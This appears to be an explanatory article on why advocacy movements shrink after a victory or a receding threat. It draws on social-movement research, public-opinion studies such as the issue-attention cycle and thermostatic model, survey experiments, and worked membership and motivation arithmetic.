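# What happens to advocacy movements after they win or the threat recedes

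## What it means for a movement to demobilize

Demobilization is the decline of a movement's collective action and of the money, members and organizations that sustain it. It can follow defeat, a police crackdown, exhaustion or even victory, and some groups that win a law or a court ruling struggle within a few years. Scholars have studied how movements decline much less than how they grow. In 2004 the sociologist Ruud Koopmans described the explanation of protest decline as "perhaps the weakest chain in social movement theory and research". The political scientist Christian Davenport repeated that verdict a decade later in *Killing Social Movements from the Outside or the Inside* (2014), a survey of the field.

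Equality Maryland, which lobbied for gay and transgender rights in Maryland, is a small example. It won same-sex marriage in the state in 2012, and also won a state-level victory on transgender inclusion. In June 2015, the week the US Supreme Court extended same-sex marriage to the whole country, the group's board announced that it might close. The director had left on June 5. According to Baltimore Fishbowl's *A Maryland LGBT Advocacy Org Was So Successful That It Might Shut*, the board said the group had struggled to raise money since the state victories and now had to choose between shrinking and closing.

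Winning may well have made donors harder to find, but it cannot fully explain Equality Maryland's money crisis, because the group had also had one four years earlier, after a defeat. The Washington Times (2011) reported that the group's marriage bill had failed in the legislature, that the group had fired its executive director, and that the board president who accused her of mismanaging the finances had then resigned. One explanation in the newspaper was that the group had concentrated on lobbying for the bill and neglected its fundraising.

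### Money, members and pressure

*The Sequencing of Social Movements* (Minkoff, 1997) defines a social movement as a collective effort to change the social structure, made at least partly outside normal institutional channels through tactics such as marches, sit-ins and boycotts. A movement organization is a formal group with its own budget, staff or membership that pursues the movement's goals. Most movements contain many such organizations, along with people who belong to none of them, so a movement doesn't necessarily shrink when one group closes. When Freedom to Marry, a national group with a single goal, chose to close after the 2015 same-sex marriage ruling, other gay-rights groups wanted its staff (*Gay Rights Focus Turns to Stopping Violence and Intolerance*, The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2015).

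Davenport counts four things as demobilization: an organization formally ends or changes its shape, its members leave (especially founders and core activists), its protest activity stops or drops sharply, or its ideas move away from its original claim. Any one of them is enough, though several normally appear together. The last criterion is hard to apply to groups that have won. After defeating an attempt to amend the state constitution against same-sex marriage, the Massachusetts group MassEquality (2007) announced that it would help campaigns in other states and begin to work on other issues. By Davenport's test, that change of aims could count as demobilization even if the group had doubled its budget. But a new goal can just as easily be how a movement that has won keeps going, so a better test is what the group can still do.

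A movement's money, members, and political pressure (how much officials expect to gain or lose by heeding the group) can fall at different speeds, so it helps to look at each separately. At the height of the 2007 campaign, MassEquality employed 22 full-time staff and 35 part-time canvassers. Later that year, according to EDGE Media Network's *What's Next for MassEquality?*, it had nine employees, a fall of 84 percent. But it also had money in the bank, eleven regional affiliates, around 200,000 supporters, and a reputation for helping its allies and hurting its opponents through two election cycles.

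It is hard to say how much of MassEquality's apparent strength was real. The supporter count came from the group itself, and people can be on a mailing list without doing anything for the cause. A reputation for swinging elections probably fades if the group sits out the next one. But any campaign lets its canvassers go after the vote, so headcount alone would have made MassEquality look far weaker than it was. Equality Maryland lost its funding first, and along with that it lost its director and faced possible closure.

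### Four situations that people run together

A full win is the simplest case. The authority grants the central demand, and the movement then has to defend and enforce it. A group loses its reason to ask for money if that was its only demand. Groups with other demands still have a reason, and The Advocate (2015) expected little or no drop in donations at gay-rights organizations that had always talked to their donors about more than marriage. *The pitfalls of winning* (2010) offers similar evidence from an older movement. It traced two American women's suffrage organizations through their own periodicals from 1910 to 1930, before and after women won the vote in 1920. How much each organization responded to friendlier or more hostile surroundings depended on its internal workings, and single-issue organizations responded more quickly. The mechanism is plausible, but two organizations are weak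 evidence for a general rule.

In a partial win, the authority grants some of the demand or something close to it. The Townsend movement, which began in 1934, wanted $200 a month for every American aged sixty or over, funded by a sales tax. It never got that, but it did influence the Social Security Act of 1935, which gave the elderly financial help on other terms. *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, a textbook chapter, uses the case to show how hard "success" is to define. A partial win can also divide supporters, so that only some of them demobilize. After 1935, people who had simply wanted help for the elderly could stop campaigning, but those committed to the Townsend Plan still had not got what they wanted.

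A symbolic concession is an official act, such as a resolution, a commission or a sympathetic speech, that signals agreement with a movement while changing little of the policy it opposes. Most supporters and donors follow the headlines rather than the policy, so they may relax as if they had won. The nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s demanded a halt to the arms race and got arms talks, an outcome somewhere between a partial win and a symbolic concession.

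In the remaining case, the threat recedes without a win. The danger shrinks, or people come to believe that it has, whether or not the movement had anything to do with it. American peace groups went through this at the end of the Cold War, having won no single decision that supporters could point to as the moment to stop. *Frame Changes and Social Movement Contraction* draws on a survey of these groups in 1988 and again in 1992, a period in which the movement contracted. The surviving groups also came to put less emphasis on US-Soviet matters, such as nuclear weapons, when they described the problem.

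How much harm a fall in donations does therefore depends on what preceded it. After a full win, a single-issue group's loss of income may do little harm, provided someone else guards the law. After a symbolic concession, the policy is still in place and the pressure against it is gone, which is close to the worst outcome for the movement. A receding threat is the hardest of the four cases to judge, because the harm depends on whether the danger returns.

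### Other routes to decline

Movements also shrink for reasons unrelated to winning. Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash did much to open up this subject in a 1966 paper. They were reacting to a model, from Max Weber and Robert Michels, in which movement organizations grow more bureaucratic and oligarchic. Garner and Zald (2012), in *Now We Are Almost Fifty!*, recalled the seminar from which the paper grew (Ash had since become Garner). The discussions there allowed for many more outcomes, in which an organization could vanish, decline, grow, split, merge with another or become more radical, depending on internal and external pressures. If that is right, age alone does not explain an organization's decline, and victory is only one possible cause.

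In *Rethinking demobilisation*, Zeller (2020) distinguishes possible causes of demobilization that affect individuals from failures of the organization. Activists may burn out and be unable to continue, or lose commitment and be unwilling to, perhaps because they no longer think protest works. An organization may fail to recruit or keep members, split between moderates and radicals, or fail to adapt when circumstances change, as when the authorities ban its demonstrations and it has no other plan.

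Repression is the most studied form of outside pressure on movements, and findings about its effects conflict. Arrests and violence frighten some people away, but they also anger others and win the movement new sympathy. Zeller concludes that repression works together with other factors or triggers them, and is neither necessary nor sufficient for demobilization.

A movement's absorption into institutions is easy to mistake for decline. Goldstone (2004) notes that scholars have mostly pictured movements as challengers outside the political system. That view leaves out activists who take jobs in a ministry or seats in a legislature. Protests become less frequent and volunteers leave, but these activists may be pursuing the same aims with more power than they had as protesters. Whether the movement has declined depends on what they do in their new positions, which a count of demonstrations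 doesn't measure.

Davenport's list of outside causes of demobilization includes one that is closely related to victory. In what he calls problem depletion, someone removes the perceived need for the movement or the perceived relevance of its claims. Zeller classes this as a form of indirect repression. That label fits when a government satisfies the moderates in order to isolate the radicals, but it fits poorly when a movement has been given what it asked for, since nobody needs to have intended any harm. The effect on fundraising may be much the same in both cases.

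In *How Social Movements Die*, Davenport (2015) uses the case of the Republic of New Africa, a black separatist organization of the late 1960s and early 1970s, to argue that internal and external causes reinforce each other. Zeller accepts this but finds Davenport's account too simple, because it pairs one internal weakness with one external pressure and treats the state as the only source of that pressure. Donors can also apply pressure by withdrawing their money, and opponents by holding rival rallies. Several causes usually have to coincide, and different combinations can produce the same outcome.

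Zeller's test case is also a useful check on theories about winning, because the movement lost. For Fair Elections formed in Russia after the disputed parliamentary vote of December 2011 and organized the largest demonstrations there since the end of the Soviet Union. It began to shrink after Vladimir Putin's inauguration in May 2012 and had ended by the middle of 2013 at the latest. Zeller points to arrests, higher fines, worn-out activists who had come to doubt that protest would achieve anything, and a coalition so broad (communists, liberals, nationalists) that it was prone to split. Nashi, a pro-Putin youth group, also held competing rallies. If the government had conceded new elections in the spring of 2012, observers might have attributed the movement's collapse to its success.

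Protest cycles can mislead observers in a similar way. The political scientist Sidney Tarrow uses the term for a period in which conflict intensifies across a whole society and spreads from the groups that moved first to others. In Minkoff's summary of his theory, early successes show that the authorities are vulnerable, so more groups join in. The new organizations compete for the same supporters and try to outdo one another with more radical tactics, which eventually drives most supporters away. Meanwhile, officials may offer limited concessions to calm the conflict. The concessions and the decline then happen at about the same time, and both result from the same escalation. Someone who saw only that a law passed and membership fell would overestimate how much the law contributed to the decline.

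Minkoff adds that the number of organizations matters. Her data on American civil rights and feminist groups from 1955 to 1985 suggest that the growth of civil rights organizations helped feminist protest spread. Past a certain point, she argues, more organizations make money and attention scarcer for all of them. Her evidence for this crowding effect is weaker and rests more on theories of how organizations compete. Still, a group may lose donors in the years after a victory because of crowding rather than the victory itself.

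Before attributing a group's decline to a win, it helps to check whether the group was already in trouble, as Equality Maryland was, and whether comparable groups that had won nothing shrank over the same years.

### How a membership shrinks when nobody quits over the win

Even where a victory really is responsible, it need not drive a single member away. Every membership organization loses people all the time, because they move house, run short of money or get bored. It stays the same size only if it replaces them. A simple equation describes this:

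next month's members = (1 − attrition) × this month's members + recruits

Attrition is the share of members who leave in a month. Suppose a hypothetical group has 10,000 members, attrition of 5 percent and 500 recruits a month. Its membership is stable because 500 people leave and 500 join. Then the group wins the law it wanted, newspapers turn to other issues, and recruits fall to 100 a month. Attrition stays at 5 percent, but membership falls to 9,600 after the first month, when 500 people leave and 100 join, and to 9,220 after the second, when 480 leave and 100 join. After two years the group has about 4,340 members.

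The decline slows as membership falls, because 5 percent of a smaller group is fewer people. Membership levels off when departures equal arrivals, which happens at 2,000 members (100 monthly recruits divided by a monthly attrition rate of 0.05). The gap between current membership and 2,000 halves about every thirteen and a half months.

Suppose instead that recruitment holds up at 500 a month but the win does send people home, and attrition doubles to 10 percent.

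| Months after the win | Recruits fall to 100, attrition stays at 5% | Recruits stay at 500, attrition rises to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 6 | 7,880 | 7,660 |
| 12 | 6,320 | 6,410 |
| 24 | 4,340 | 5,400 |
| 60 | 2,370 | 5,010 |

For the first year the two groups are almost the same size, never differing by more than about 240 members, but one needs new people and the other needs to give its existing people a reason to stay. A director who looks only at the total could easily spend that year on the wrong remedy. The same arithmetic applies to monthly donors.

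In real organizations, recent joiners may leave faster than veterans, in which case attrition falls as the group shrinks to its core and the decline ends sooner. Recruitment can prolong the decline, because members bring in their friends and a smaller group has fewer members to do so. If a group gains one recruit a month for every hundred members and still loses 5 percent, it shrinks by 4 percent a month, halves in about seventeen months, and does not level off at 2,000 or any other size.

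## How public attention fades once government acts

A group that replaces lost supporters with new recruits depends on strangers noticing its issue, and strangers can stop noticing without changing their minds about it. Salience is how important people consider an issue compared with others, whichever side they take. Gupta (2015), in *Anthony Downs, “Up and Down with Ecology”*, separates holding an opinion on an issue from paying attention to it. Cole, Ehret and colleagues (2022) similarly distinguish supporting climate policy from giving it priority, which matters because governments have limited money and time. A voter may favor a carbon tax for twenty years and never rank it among the country's five biggest problems. She is unlikely to donate or come to a meeting, so a movement that relies on people like her can lose much of its income while its poll numbers hold steady.

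### Downs's five stages

The best-known account of how public attention fades comes from the economist Anthony Downs. In *Up and down with ecology* (1972), he argued that American attention rarely stays on one domestic problem for long, even when the problem is serious and unsolved. At the time, interest in the environment was surging and had grown much faster than the environment itself had changed. *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), a blog post, reprints his description of the cycle's five stages.

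In the pre-problem stage, the bad condition exists and may alarm some experts, but the public pays little attention. Conditions are usually worse at this stage than when people start to care, and Downs thought this had been true of poverty, racism and malnutrition in the United States. Then a dramatic event, such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967, brings on "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm". People are frightened but confident that the country can fix the problem quickly without changing much about itself.

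In the third stage, the public slowly realizes how hard the problem would be to solve. A solution would be expensive, but the larger difficulty is that many people benefit from whatever causes the problem. Cars produce smog, for example, but millions of Americans like being able to drive. In the fourth stage, interest declines as some people get discouraged, some avoid the subject because they find it threatening, and others get bored. By then another issue has usually reached its own second stage and draws attention because it is new.

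In the post-problem stage, the issue gets less public attention, though interest occasionally revives. Its position still differs from where it started, because the government may have set up agencies and programs while people were interested, and Downs thought these almost always survive. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, created for the War on Poverty. By 1972 poverty had faded as a public issue, but the office still existed and many of its programs were having some success, though with far less money than they needed to reduce poverty decisively.

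Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle, and that these tend to meet three conditions. First, most people don't suffer from the problem directly (he said usually less than 15 percent of the population does). Second, the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority. Third, it isn't exciting in itself, or is no longer exciting, as when the riots ended and television could no longer show them each night.

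A movement's win can come at different points in the issue-attention cycle. The public might recoil from the cost before any law passes, or only once officials try to carry one out. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, pointed out that this order makes a large difference, because if the law passes first, early enthusiasm has already produced agencies that will remain when people lose interest. A movement that gets only speeches while attention is high has much less left once attention fades.

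### Looking for the cycle in fifty years of government

Downs relied on his own impressions of environmental politics. Peters and Hogwood looked for the cycle in the structure of the US federal government, using 2,071 organizational changes between March 1933 and July 1982. They coded each change as the creation, replacement, or abolition of an organization. They counted organizations rather than dollars because a budget can grow automatically as more people qualify for a benefit, whereas somebody has to decide to create an agency.

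Almost every policy area had at least one clear peak decade, and the peaks came at different times. Agriculture and public works peaked in the 1930s, welfare and transportation in the 1960s, and energy and the environment in the 1970s. A peak decade alone is weak evidence of a surge of interest, because any series that goes up and down has one. Activity spread evenly over five decades would put 20 percent in each. The environment had 67 percent of its activity in the 1970s, which clearly fits a surge. Natural resources looks much less like a single surge, with 29 percent in the 1970s and an earlier high of 26 percent in the 1930s.

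In the areas where Peters and Hogwood could make the comparison, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. Much of this later activity involved replacing existing bodies. In commerce, for example, replacements rose from 38 percent of all changes in the 1930s to 76 percent in the 1940s. Abolitions also count as activity, so a busy decade isn't necessarily a good one for the cause. Still, the government also tended to create new bodies more often after the peak than before, which supports Downs's view that an issue keeps some of the ground it gained.

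Peters and Hogwood then compared these peaks with 79 Gallup polls, taken between 1935 and 1981, that asked people to name the country's most important problem. In seven of twelve policy areas, government activity and public concern peaked in the same decade. In four others, government activity peaked a decade later, and it peaked first only in social welfare. At least one of these entries must be wrong. Commerce is listed among the four late areas, but government activity on it peaked in the 1930s, so public concern would have had to peak in the 1920s, before the polls began. If the general order is right, governments often do the most on an issue when public interest is at its peak or already falling. Some movements would then win just before a decline in attention that would have happened anyway.

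Some issues don't follow the cycle. Peters and Hogwood set apart wars and energy crises, where outside events decide how long people pay attention. Nobody could have expected the public to lose interest in the Second World War, for example. Economic conditions are another exception. *Issue-attention cycle* notes that they are a perennial concern in Gallup's surveys, while most other issues come and go. That fits Downs's first condition, because a recession hurts or worries nearly everyone. Even the environment may have been an imperfect example of the cycle, because Downs expected its cycle to last longer than most, according to Power Line, a conservative blog.

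Public interest in a problem can also rise and collapse within two or three years, which Peters and Hogwood's figures would not show because they are grouped by decade. The figures are fairly good evidence that government activity comes in waves and leaves something behind, but much weaker evidence that the public goes through Downs's stages in order.

### The public as a thermostat

In Downs's account people lose interest because a solution costs too much and other news displaces the problem. Government action can also reduce the demand for more action directly, by giving people part of what they wanted. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, put this in a short equation:

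relative preference = preferred level of policy − actual level of policy

The relative preference is how much more or less the public wants the government to do than it is doing now. Surveys nearly always measure this, because they ask whether the government should do or spend more, and seldom how much it should do in total. When policy moves toward the level people prefer, the gap shrinks and so does the demand for further change, much as a heater switches off when a room reaches the set temperature.

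Suppose the strictness of pollution rules ranged from 0 to 100, and the typical voter wanted it at 70.

| Situation | Preferred level | Actual level | Relative preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a new law | 70 | 40 | +30 |
| After the law | 70 | 60 | +10 |
| After a much stricter law | 70 | 80 | −10 |
| After the first law, once pollution seems less dangerous | 55 | 60 | −5 |

The first law cuts the demand for stricter rules by two thirds, even though voters haven't changed their minds about how strict the rules should be. A campaign that only polled people on whether the government should do more would think it was losing support. In the last row, the threat recedes. The rules stay the same but the preferred level of strictness drops, so people who once wanted stricter rules would now accept slightly looser ones.

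None of these voters wants to go back to the old rules. Repeal would return policy to 40, which is 30 points below what the typical voter wants in the second and third rows and 15 points below in the fourth. Even the voter who thinks the stricter law went too far is only 10 points from it, so she would keep it rather than repeal it. Thermostatic response makes the next law harder to pass, but it helps opponents much less in repealing the last one. They have a better chance if they propose loosening a law slightly after it has gone further than voters wanted.

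### Where the thermostat works

Wlezien tested the model on American opinion about federal spending between 1977 and 1991. The surveys asked whether the country was spending too much, too little or about the right amount in various areas. He defined net support for spending as the percentage answering "too little" minus the percentage answering "too much".

The model fit the defense data well. When Congress raised defense appropriations by 1 percent after inflation, net support for further increases was about 2.7 points lower than it would otherwise have been. Opinion also followed the apparent threat. A one-point rise in net dislike of the Soviet Union (the share of people who disliked it minus the share who liked it) added about two thirds of a point to net support that year and slightly less the year after. Both spending and the perceived threat therefore seem to affect support, although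 the defense result rests on only fifteen annual observations.

The response to social spending was much weaker, at about 0.18 points for each 1 percent. People mostly reacted to the total for social programs, not to what Congress gave a particular program such as education or health. An education campaign could therefore find the public less eager for school spending after a year in which most of the new money went to health. Wlezien found no reliable response for crime, foreign aid or space exploration, and he suspected that people don't learn much about those budgets. On an obscure issue, a win may do little to satisfy the public because few people know it has happened.

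Wlezien found that opinion responded to appropriations, the decisions to spend, and showed no separate response to the later spending. If the same holds for other kinds of law, movements face falling demand for more action when the legislature votes, perhaps years before anyone can tell whether the law works. Few people read appropriations bills. In an interview published by the Niskanen Center, *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Stuart Soroka and Wlezien say the public learns about policy from television and newspaper coverage, which they find gives a good signal of where policy is heading. In their view, the whole public responds, including people who follow politics only loosely.

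In *What moves (spending) mood?*, Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin (2025) studied American opinion on education, the environment, health and welfare from 1973 to 2019. They again found that people respond to overall social spending, and they rejected the idea that a separate thermostat for each issue explains why opinions on the four move together. They also found a response to the president's party, which Wlezien had not found in 1995. When a Democrat is president, people want less additional social spending, apparently because they assume it is already rising. A movement may therefore lose some of its urgency when a sympathetic president takes office, even if it has not yet won anything.

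Evidence from other countries is thinner. Researchers have applied the model to Canada and Britain, and suggested that federalism and the balance of power between executive and legislature affect how well the public can follow policy. Van Hauwaert and colleagues list many countries, including Spain, Japan and Uruguay, where opinions on different issues rise and fall together. But opinions can move together for other reasons, such as a growing economy, so this pattern doesn't show that people in those countries are reacting to what their governments do.

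The model also suits some victories better than others. A budget can always go up or down a little, so it makes sense to ask whether people want more. It is harder to say what "more" would mean after a court has recognized a right or a treaty has banned a weapon. Someone who thinks the government is doing about the right amount also has less reason to rank the issue highly, but Wlezien's figures measure relative preference, not salience.

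### Reassurance without results

The thermostat works as intended only if the public knows roughly what the government has done. But in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), the political scientist Murray Edelman argued that much official action serves to reassure people who are too scattered to check its results, while organized groups keep getting the tangible benefits.

Suppose a legislature creates a commission to police an industry. Millions of customers each have a small stake in its work, and hardly any of them will follow its hearings. They mostly learn that the commission exists, which is enough to calm them. The firms have a great deal at stake and are few enough to organize, so they send lawyers to every hearing and bargain over each rule. After ten years, they may have kept most of what the law threatened to take from them, even if the legislators were sincere.

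In Wlezien's equation, demand for more policy depends on the level of policy that people believe they have. If a symbolic concession such as this commission convinces the typical voter that pollution rules have risen from 40 to 60 when they are still at 40, her demand for more falls from 30 to 10, exactly as it would after a real law.

The spending studies offer some support for Edelman. When the public responds to the president's party, or to a spending decision before the money arrives, it is responding to signals about policy rather than to results. But an appropriation is a real decision, and Americans tracked defense appropriations quite accurately for fifteen years, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that officials can soothe the public at will.

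Matthew Cahn summarizes Edelman as believing that effective elites arouse anxiety in order to quell it. Cahn adds that the tactic needs a credible speaker with a simple message, and an audience that is either already sympathetic or anxious and unsure. It works better when the message matches what many people have experienced. A new commission on electricity prices will therefore have trouble reassuring people whose bills keep rising. It should be much easier to reassure them about a danger they can't observe, such as a remote chance of catastrophe.

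### Experiments on perceived progress

Experiments can test whether a feeling of progress lowers support for further action, because researchers can create that feeling in only some participants. Most of this work concerns climate policy. Seth Werfel, then a graduate student at Stanford, ran his study in Japan, where the government had encouraged people to save electricity after the 2011 Fukushima accident. He asked about 12,000 people whether they supported a higher tax on carbon emissions (Kubota, 2017, *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts*). Half also received a checklist for marking the ways they saved energy at home. On average, this group was about 13 percent less likely to support the tax.

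Werfel then sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not received it the first time. Opposition to government action rose most among those who ticked the most boxes. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because people who save a lot of energy differ from others in many ways, but it fits the idea that a longer list feels like more progress. A list with only one very easy action had no effect. Werfel also tested another explanation, that people felt morally good about themselves and so excused themselves from doing more, but the results were inconclusive.

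Filling in the checklist about light switches and air conditioning also seems to have made the issue less important to people. Werfel's *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017), which surveyed more than 14,000 participants in total, says the effect may have come partly from a fall in how important people thought energy and environmental sustainability were. Some apparently felt that the country had less need to worry about the subject.

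In Werfel's study the progress came from people's own efforts. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein (2019) tested something closer to a movement's partial win by offering people a weak policy alongside a strong one. The weak policy was a nudge, which Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, defines as a slight push that does not limit freedom of choice. This nudge would enroll households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. The strong policy was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. In the first experiment, with 201 people, 70 percent supported the tax when it was the only option. When people could choose the tax, the nudge or both, 55 percent supported the tax, either alone or with the nudge.

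A repeat of this experiment with about 400 people found a smaller drop, from 72 to 63 percent, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Later versions gave clearer results. In one, support for a tax that the researchers described as painful fell from 45 to 26 percent when the green nudge was available, but did not change when the alternative was a nudge to save for retirement. So people weren't just reluctant to approve two policies at once. The effect also appeared among graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had influenced policy in their jobs. Of those who considered the tax first, 76 percent supported it, compared with 59 percent of those who considered the nudge first. Fordham University's *Nudges toward climate change action may discourage more effective activism* reports a total of six surveys and more than 4,000 participants.

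The last experiment is the most useful for a campaign because it found a way to reverse the drop in support. Support for the tax was 70 percent when people considered it first and 60 percent when they considered the nudge first. When the researchers added that the nudge would have only a small effect on total emissions, support for the tax went back up to 72 percent, and support for the nudge hardly changed. A movement that accepts a weak law can apparently say how weak it is without turning people against the law, though this evidence comes only from a survey.

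Other researchers have had mixed results. Knook, Dorner and Stahlmann-Brown (2022), in *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support*, studied owners of small rural properties in New Zealand. According to Landcare Research's *Crowding out*, some of the 1,846 respondents first read about the importance of individual action on energy and waste, and this lowered their support for climate policy in agriculture. The reading was less likely to lower their support for biodiversity policy. The main contrary evidence comes from *Moderating spillover* (2021), in which Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber found that reflecting on one's own sustainable behavior rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. Support fell only under particular conditions, such as when the policy seemed to put its costs on individuals rather than industry.

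The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. The carbon taxes that Werfel and Hagmann's group asked about would cost households money, so their respondents had a reason to welcome news that enough was already being done. People may not look for such an excuse when somebody else pays. If so, perceived progress should reduce support for higher fuel taxes more than support for rules on a few large companies. Raimi recommends presenting small actions as steps toward the larger goal of limiting climate change, so that taking one reminds people how much remains to be done.

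These are all short surveys about policies the respondents did not have to live with, so they can't show how long the effect lasts after a real law passes. They are also weak evidence about committed activists. Werfel said it would be "way too strong" to apply his findings to someone who had spent a lifetime on environmental causes. The findings apply better to loosely attached supporters, the group that supplies most of a movement's new recruits.

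## Threat and opportunity as reasons to join and stay

Sociologists who study protest give two main explanations for why people on the edge of a movement join it. People join because success looks likely (opportunity) or because they expect harm if they do nothing (threat). A campaign can appeal to both hope and fear, but a win changes them in different ways, so it matters which one brought people in.

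During the 1980s and 1990s, researchers paid more attention to opportunities, such as quarrels among the powerful, easier access to officials or a lull in repression, than to threats. In *The Role of Threat in Collective Action* (2019), the sociologist Paul Almeida reviews the work that has since renewed attention to threat.

Much of that work builds on Charles Tilly's *From Mobilization to Revolution* (1978), which put threat and opportunity on one scale. Tilly rated a change in a group's circumstances from −1, if it wiped out everything the group cared about, to +1, if it gave the group everything it wanted. He then multiplied the size of the change by its probability, using the chance of the gain if the group acted (an opportunity) or of the harm if it didn't (a threat). The larger the result, the more collective action he expected.

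Tilly thought threat would usually have a stronger effect than opportunity, partly because a group can meet a threat with the habits and contacts it already has. European peasants could gather their neighbors to chase off a tax collector, but had much more trouble sending a delegation to the capital to ask for lower taxes. People also value what they own more when someone tries to take it, and they tend to read a threat to one interest as a threat to many. Tilly offered these as hypotheses rather than findings.

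### What a win does to the calculation

A small extension of Tilly's idea shows what happens after a victory:

reason to act = (chance of gain × size of gain) + w × (reduction in chance of loss × size of loss)

The letter w stands for any extra weight people give to losses. The formula uses the reduction in the chance of loss, rather than the whole chance as Tilly did, because people have little reason to fight a harm they can't make less likely. People act when the total exceeds the burden of acting.

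Suppose a campaign wants a law to protect a forest. Part of the forest is already a park, worth 30 points to supporters, and the law would protect another 40 points' worth. Campaigning gives the law a 25 percent chance of passing and lowers the chance of losing the existing park by 20 percentage points. Supporters weigh losses twice as heavily as gains, and acting takes 15 points' worth of effort. If they win, they will have 70 points' worth of forest to lose and only 10 more that they still want to gain.

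| Situation | From possible gains | From losses avoided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 0.25 × 40 = 10 | 2 × 0.20 × 30 = 12 | 22 |
| After the law | 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 | 2 × 0.02 × 70 = 2.8 | 5.3 |
| After the law, with a serious repeal bill | 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 | 2 × 0.20 × 70 = 28 | 30.5 |
| No law, but developers lose interest | 0.25 × 40 = 10 | 2 × 0.02 × 30 = 1.2 | 11.2 |

After the win, supporters have more to lose than ever, but they stop taking part because a loss seems unlikely. A serious repeal bill then gives them a stronger reason to act than they had before the law, mostly because losses count double. Without that weighting, the totals before the law and during the repeal fight would be almost equal, at 16 and 16.5.

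These are beliefs about chances, so a symbolic concession can lead supporters to leave just as a real law can. But beliefs can also help a movement. Tilly assumed that groups project recent trends forward, so a group that finds the government responsive will expect it to stay responsive. A win may therefore make people think the next demand is more likely to succeed, but this helps only if they value that demand highly. Doubling the chance of gaining the last 10 points of forest would add just 2.5 to the total.

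### Why losses weigh more

Loss aversion is the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. It is part of prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. A loss-averse person might turn down a coin toss that would win her $150 or cost her $100, although the bet favors her.

People see something as a loss when they already regard it as theirs. The extra forest was a possible gain while the campaign was asking for it, and it becomes a possible loss once the law has protected it, though that shift may take time. Almeida observes that people often resist attempts to weaken rights they have had long enough to get used to, so a movement could find it harder to defend a law in its first year than in its twentieth. In one recent case of a long-held right, Good Authority's *What does the Kansas vote tell us about the future of abortion*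 reported a poll in which opponents of the 2022 ruling against a constitutional right to abortion were more likely to be politically active than its supporters.

Kelly Bergstrand (2014) applied loss aversion and omission bias to the grievances behind social movements. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm that someone causes more harshly than harm that someone allows. By this reasoning, a company that cuts down an old wood should provoke more protest than an agency that fails to plant a new one with as many trees. A movement that has won may face the less provocative kind of harm, because laws often weaken through missed inspections and unfilled posts, without open attack.

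### Threat needs organizations

Many serious threats produce no movement. Almeida argues that people also need what he calls a resource infrastructure, which includes organizations, money, contacts and experience of earlier campaigns. In the spring of 2006, a bill in Congress to treat undocumented immigrants more harshly set off marches in hundreds of US cities and towns. A study of four low-income cities in California's Central Valley, which Almeida cites, found that protests lasted much longer in those that had denser activist networks before the bill.

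El Salvador, the country Almeida has studied most closely, shows how far people may go when a government takes back a freedom. Its military regime loosened its control in the 1960s, then rigged four national elections in a row between 1972 and 1978. After huge nonviolent demonstrations failed to stop the fraud, many supporters of the center-left parties eventually backed revolutionary groups, and the country entered a long civil war. The freer years probably mattered too, since they gave opposition parties and civic groups time to form.

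Threat and opportunity can arrive together. *Threat (and Opportunity)* (Goldstone and Tilly, 2001) opens with South Africa in the 1980s, where black trade unions had become legal and foreign support was growing, but local councils were evicting tenants and the government declared a state of emergency in 1985. Protest accelerated, and a front of 575 organizations coordinated part of it. Doug McAdam and colleagues (2010) compared eleven oil and gas pipeline projects across sixteen developing countries and found conflict most often where people faced both a threat, such as environmental damage, and an opportunity, such as a public consultation.

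This makes the repeal row in the table too optimistic for some movements. Supporters may have good reason to return, but a group that has closed its office and deleted its mailing list can't easily call them back.

### Nine thousand letters

The most direct test of the two appeals is the field experiment in *Threat as a Motivator of Political Activism* (Miller and Krosnick, 2004). In the late 1990s, Miller and Krosnick worked with NARAL Ohio, an abortion-rights group, to mail letters to 9,000 registered Democratic women who were not members. The women lived in areas of Franklin County, Ohio, where the group already had many members.

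Each woman received one of three letters at random. The threat letter warned that powerful members of Congress were working to restrict abortion. The opportunity letter described powerful members who were working to remove restrictions. The control letter mentioned neither effort. All three asked for a membership contribution and offered a postcard to President Clinton, which the recipient could sign and return. After subtracting undeliverable mail, the results were:

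| Letter | Delivered | Donors | Signed postcards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 2,530 | 11 (0.43%) | 23 (0.91%) |
| Opportunity | 2,559 | 10 (0.39%) | 39 (1.52%) |
| Control | 2,589 | 6 (0.23%) | 28 (1.08%) |

Miller and Krosnick conclude that threat increased donations but not postcards to the president, while opportunity increased postcards but not donations. They suggest that people facing a legislative fight want to fund a lobby that can wage it, whereas people who hear of a favorable bill want to encourage a sympathetic president.

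The donation result is weak evidence. The threat letter brought in 11 donors, the opportunity letter 10, and the control letter 6. The threat letter's lead over the control letter was significant only by a lenient statistical standard. If the two had worked equally well, chance alone would have given the threat letter a lead at least that large about 15 percent of the time. The control letter also wasn't neutral, because it opened by claiming that abortion was harder to obtain than at any time since *Roe v. Wade*.

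The difference in postcards between the opportunity and threat letters is more convincing. Chance would produce a lead of at least 39 to 23 for the opportunity letter only about 3 percent of the time, although Miller and Krosnick tested each letter against the control and not against the other. They had considered that good news might make people leave the work to others, as the economist Mancur Olson's theory of free riding would suggest, but the postcard results show no sign of this.

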